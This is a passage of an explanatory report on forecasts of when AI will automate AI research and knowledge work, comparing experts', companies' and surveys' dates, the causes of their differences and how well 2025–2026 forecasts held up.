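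- **During 2025:** Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later. Only Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, moved his earlier.
- **January to April 2026:** Everyone who published a revision moved earlier.

News coverage lagged behind these changes. In early 2026 HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reported that Kokotajlo's group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, said in the article that many people had moved their dates later as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. Some of them were already reconsidering those later dates when the article appeared.

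In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin describes finishing a video on why experts had become more sceptical just as opinion reversed. The main cause of the reversal was Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers found they could trust with substantial projects. In January, Wiblin would have been "pretty shocked" by full automation of AI R&D in 2027. By July, he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. Overall, his forecasts moved about a year earlier.

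The FutureSearch forecaster has a feeling about which way the next revision will go, and sees this as a reason to revise now. Suppose a forecaster gives automation by 2028 a 30% chance, but is 90% sure that next month's news will raise this to 40%. A consistent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold next month, weighted by their likelihood. The current forecast should therefore be at least 0.9 × 40%, or 36%.

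This rule applies to the probability of automation by a fixed date, not to the median date, which can predictably drift later as time passes without the event. A run of revisions in one direction does not prove that forecasters made a mistake, because surprising news can point the same way several times. When 15 forecasters read the same news, their revisions are much weaker evidence than 15 independent opinions would be.

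### OpenAI's targets

OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it has reached the September goal. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra that month, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

Latent Space tested the model before its release and found that it could do much of a junior AI engineer's work, such as watching training runs, finding problems and restarting, for about $6 an hour. This supports OpenAI's claim, though the newsletter depended on OpenAI for early access, and OpenAI itself decided what counted as an intern.

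Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the automated researcher an "internal goal" and said the company might completely miss it, HotNews.ro reports. March 2028 is therefore a target, not OpenAI's median forecast. A company can sensibly aim for a date it has only a 20% chance of meeting if the deadline makes people work faster.

### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic predicted in a submission to the White House that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had described this as AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

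Greenblatt examined the prediction in late 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He worked out that such AI would be able to do three things:

1. Advance AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people would.
2. Do virtually all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory in most relevant scientific fields.
3. Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power for perhaps a quarter of such work in the US.

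If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Greenblatt will count the prediction as false. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic did not give a probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%. On that assumption, Anthropic's Brier penalty is 0.25 whether or not the prediction comes true. Greenblatt's is less than 0.01 if it fails and 0.88 if it comes true.

Greenblatt also worked backwards from March 2027 to find out what AI should be able to do along the way if Anthropic was right.

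| Date | What AI should be able to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Most engineering tasks that take a day | OpenAI's agents completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks |
| June 2026 | Most tasks that take two weeks | METR measured a 50% time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview |
| September 2026 | Most tasks that take many months | GPT-6 Astra can do about half of METR's week-long tasks |
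| December 2026 | All research engineering | Anthropic found none of its research work fully automated in August |
| February 2027 | All AI R&D | Not yet due |

He suggested halving METR's horizons to estimate how AI would do on engineering tasks inside a company. That reduces GPT-6 Astra's horizon from 40 hours to 20. If "many months" means at least three, or about 500 working hours, AI was 4.6 doublings short of the September milestone, or about 17 months at the current pace.

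AI looks much closer to Greenblatt's timeline in its users' reports. The timeline has engineers working 1.8 times as fast in March and almost three times as fast in June. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in April, though they probably overestimated it. Task success is the better test of this prediction, because AI can make engineers much faster without being able to replace them.

Greenblatt's own expectations about time horizons were too cautious. In late 2025 he extended METR's trend to a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, but GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours. Progress has been faster than that trend but much slower than Anthropic's prediction required.

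The company's co-founder Jack Clark also seems to doubt the official date. In May 2026 he put the chance of fully autonomous AI R&D at more than 60% by the end of 2028 but only about 30% by the end of 2027, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). Powerful AI has to be able to automate AI research, so by his numbers the chance that it arrives by early 2027 must be below 30%.

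*AI #193*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic has since told investors it "may imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. This milestone is much weaker than powerful AI. Companies also have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might happen, so the statement is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks it is to meet the definition soon.

### The forecasts side by side

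The last column of the table groups forecasts of similar events. Forecasts in the same group can be roughly compared, while those marked "None" can't be compared with any others in the table.

| Who | Event | Median date or other statement | Made | Source | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and co-authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI research |
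| Jack Clark | Fully autonomous AI R&D | Over 60% by end of 2028 | May 2026 | X-Risk Daily | AI research |
| Ajeya Cotra | Parity in AI research | About 2030 | April 2026 | Planned Obsolescence | AI research |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Full automation of AI R&D | Just under 30% by end of 2028 | April 2026 | Redwood Research | AI research |
| Thomas Kwa | 99% automation of AI R&D | Late 2032 | February 2026 | METR | AI research |
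| Kokotajlo, Lifland and co-authors | AI able to do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Cognitive work |
| Anthropic (company prediction) | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027, no probability | March 2025 | Redwood Research | Cognitive work |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 2026 | Astral Codex Ten | Cognitive work |
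| LEAP experts (survey) | AGI in non-physical work | About 2057, or 2050 if it arrives this century | April to May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Cognitive work |
| AI researchers (survey) | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | December 2024 | AI Impacts | All work |
| AI researchers (survey) | Full automation of labor | 2098 | December 2024 | AI Impacts | All work |
| Anson Ho (own job) | AI able to do large parts of his current work | 2027 to 2029 | February 2026 | Epoch AI | None |
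| Anthropic staff (own jobs) | AI able to do 80% of their work | More than half expect it by 2030 | 2026 | Sacher and colleagues | None |
| Ege Erdil | Companies find an algorithm as good as the brain's | Over 10% by 2030 | 2025 | Erdil | None |
| Metaculus community | AGI, definition not stated | 2033 | Early 2026 | TechBullion | None |
| OpenAI (target) | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | October 2025 | HotNews.ro | None |

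Some rows differ in important ways even within a group. For example, Kwa's date is the latest partly because his event is one of the most demanding in the AI research group.

### Why the dates differ

We can estimate how much each cause matters by finding two forecasts that differ mainly in that respect.

| Cause | Forecasts compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a survey question | AI Impacts' two milestones, put to random parts of one sample | 56 years |
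| Who makes the forecast | Alexander and LEAP's experts on cognitive work, both in 2026 | About 23 years |
| Definition, for someone who expects AI soon | Cotra's adequacy and supremacy | About 3 years |
| Newer evidence | Kokotajlo's automated coder, start of 2026 and August 2026 | About 2 years |
| Judgement, with the same model and data | Kokotajlo and Lifland in August 2026 | About 2 years |
| Company stake and inside knowledge | Clark and Greenblatt on AI R&D by the end of 2028 | 60% against 30% |

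Question wording matters most within the AI Impacts surveys, but it can't explain why individuals give earlier dates than LEAP's experts. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, while LEAP's definition of AGI allows it to fail at a tenth of them. Yet Lifland and colleagues give their harder milestone at least a 35% chance before 2028, while LEAP's experts give their easier one only about a 20% chance by 2039.

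Newer evidence explains only part of this gap. LEAP's experts answered before METR's report, but Greenblatt also made his April forecast before it, and his median for AI that outperforms top experts was mid-2032, according to the summary of his post. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody slows development, which also makes their dates earlier, but this probably can't explain a difference of decades.

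The largest cause is therefore probably who makes the forecast. People who think AI will transform the economy within ten years have more reason to study the question and publish regular updates than people who expect little change. LEAP recruits experts for their standing in their field, so it includes many who would never have published a date. This difference in selection isn't evidence that either group is right.

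The individuals also follow new models more closely, which is an advantage. But inside knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference, because LEAP's industry experts and academics gave similar forecasts. Company staff might still know more about how fast AI research is progressing.

METR's report is evidence that they do. thezvi asks why the report surprised so many people when the companies had already said AI was speeding up their work. Outsiders had discounted those statements, partly because the companies profit from attention. Clark's 60% estimate may therefore reflect what he has seen inside Anthropic as well as his stake in the company.

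A forecaster's personal stake probably matters less than the other causes. The AI Futures Project sells no AI and wants companies to pause, yet its dates are as early as Clark's or earlier. It may have a different bias, since an early date makes a pause seem more urgent. But people with opposite interests arrived at similar dates, so commercial interest alone is a poor explanation for early forecasts.

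Some disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same definition and data, because nobody can yet answer several questions that Wiblin lists. AI might need the insight of a star researcher to automate its own development, or speed and numbers might be enough. It is also unclear how much training on tasks with checkable answers would improve AI at messy work. Even fully automated research could be slow if it has to wait for computing power. Wiblin still thinks there is a real chance that AI will take until the mid-2030s to transform the world.

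### The record for 2025 and 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
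| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
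| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The 53% for programming probably counts every problem that any model had solved. The best single model scored 33%, still well above Todd's forecast.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he expected its later pace to be halfway between the old and new trends, but it stayed on the new one. He also misread low scores. When a benchmark score doubles at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that seems to have barely started may be only a few doublings from a high score.

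In three of the five formal forecasts he reviewed, the result fell within his stated range. LEAP's ranges should contain about half of the results, so he judged his uncertainty about right, although in both misses he had predicted much slower progress than occurred. He did far worse on mathematics, where he had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. AI did solve one, which gives his forecast a Brier penalty of 0.86.

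Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and so far it hasn't had one. People who inferred from the benchmark results that jobs would disappear just as fast would have been wrong.

Some people forecast faster progress than occurred. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, and Greenblatt thinks this did not happen. In July 2026, Wiblin cited Anthropic's figure of 80% for the company's own code. TechBullion reports that Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

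Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in 6 months, we should expect it in 6 to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer periods, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and the end of 2030, and OpenAI's automated researcher between March 2028 and early 2033. Nobody has tested the rule on predictions that far ahead.

The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress overall than has occurred. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 75%, a development that the scenario expected after 12 months would take 16 months.

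The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The speed-up of research by AI, which matters most for automation, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Yet in November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change in nine months suggests both that AI improved quickly and that the measurements were poor. The scenario also wrongly predicted that China would have combined its AI projects by mid-2026, and it overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

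General yearly predictions have a mixed record too. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, graded ten of its own predictions from 2025. Two came true, five partly did and three failed. The new edition predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to grade that prediction fairly.

The best individuals beat the group averages on AI progress in this period, but we know who they were only in hindsight. When almost every forecast is too low, the person with the highest one looks best, whether from skill or from habitual optimism. Todd also graded his own forecasts, and people whose forecasts failed badly are less likely to publish a review.

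The averages did badly because averaging can't correct an error that forecasters share. Suppose two people forecast scores of 20% and 40% on a benchmark. If the result is 30%, their average is right, although each was ten points off. If the result is 94%, their average is 64 points too low, about as far off as the typical individual. In most of the misses in 2025 and 2026, the individual forecasts were wrong in the same direction.
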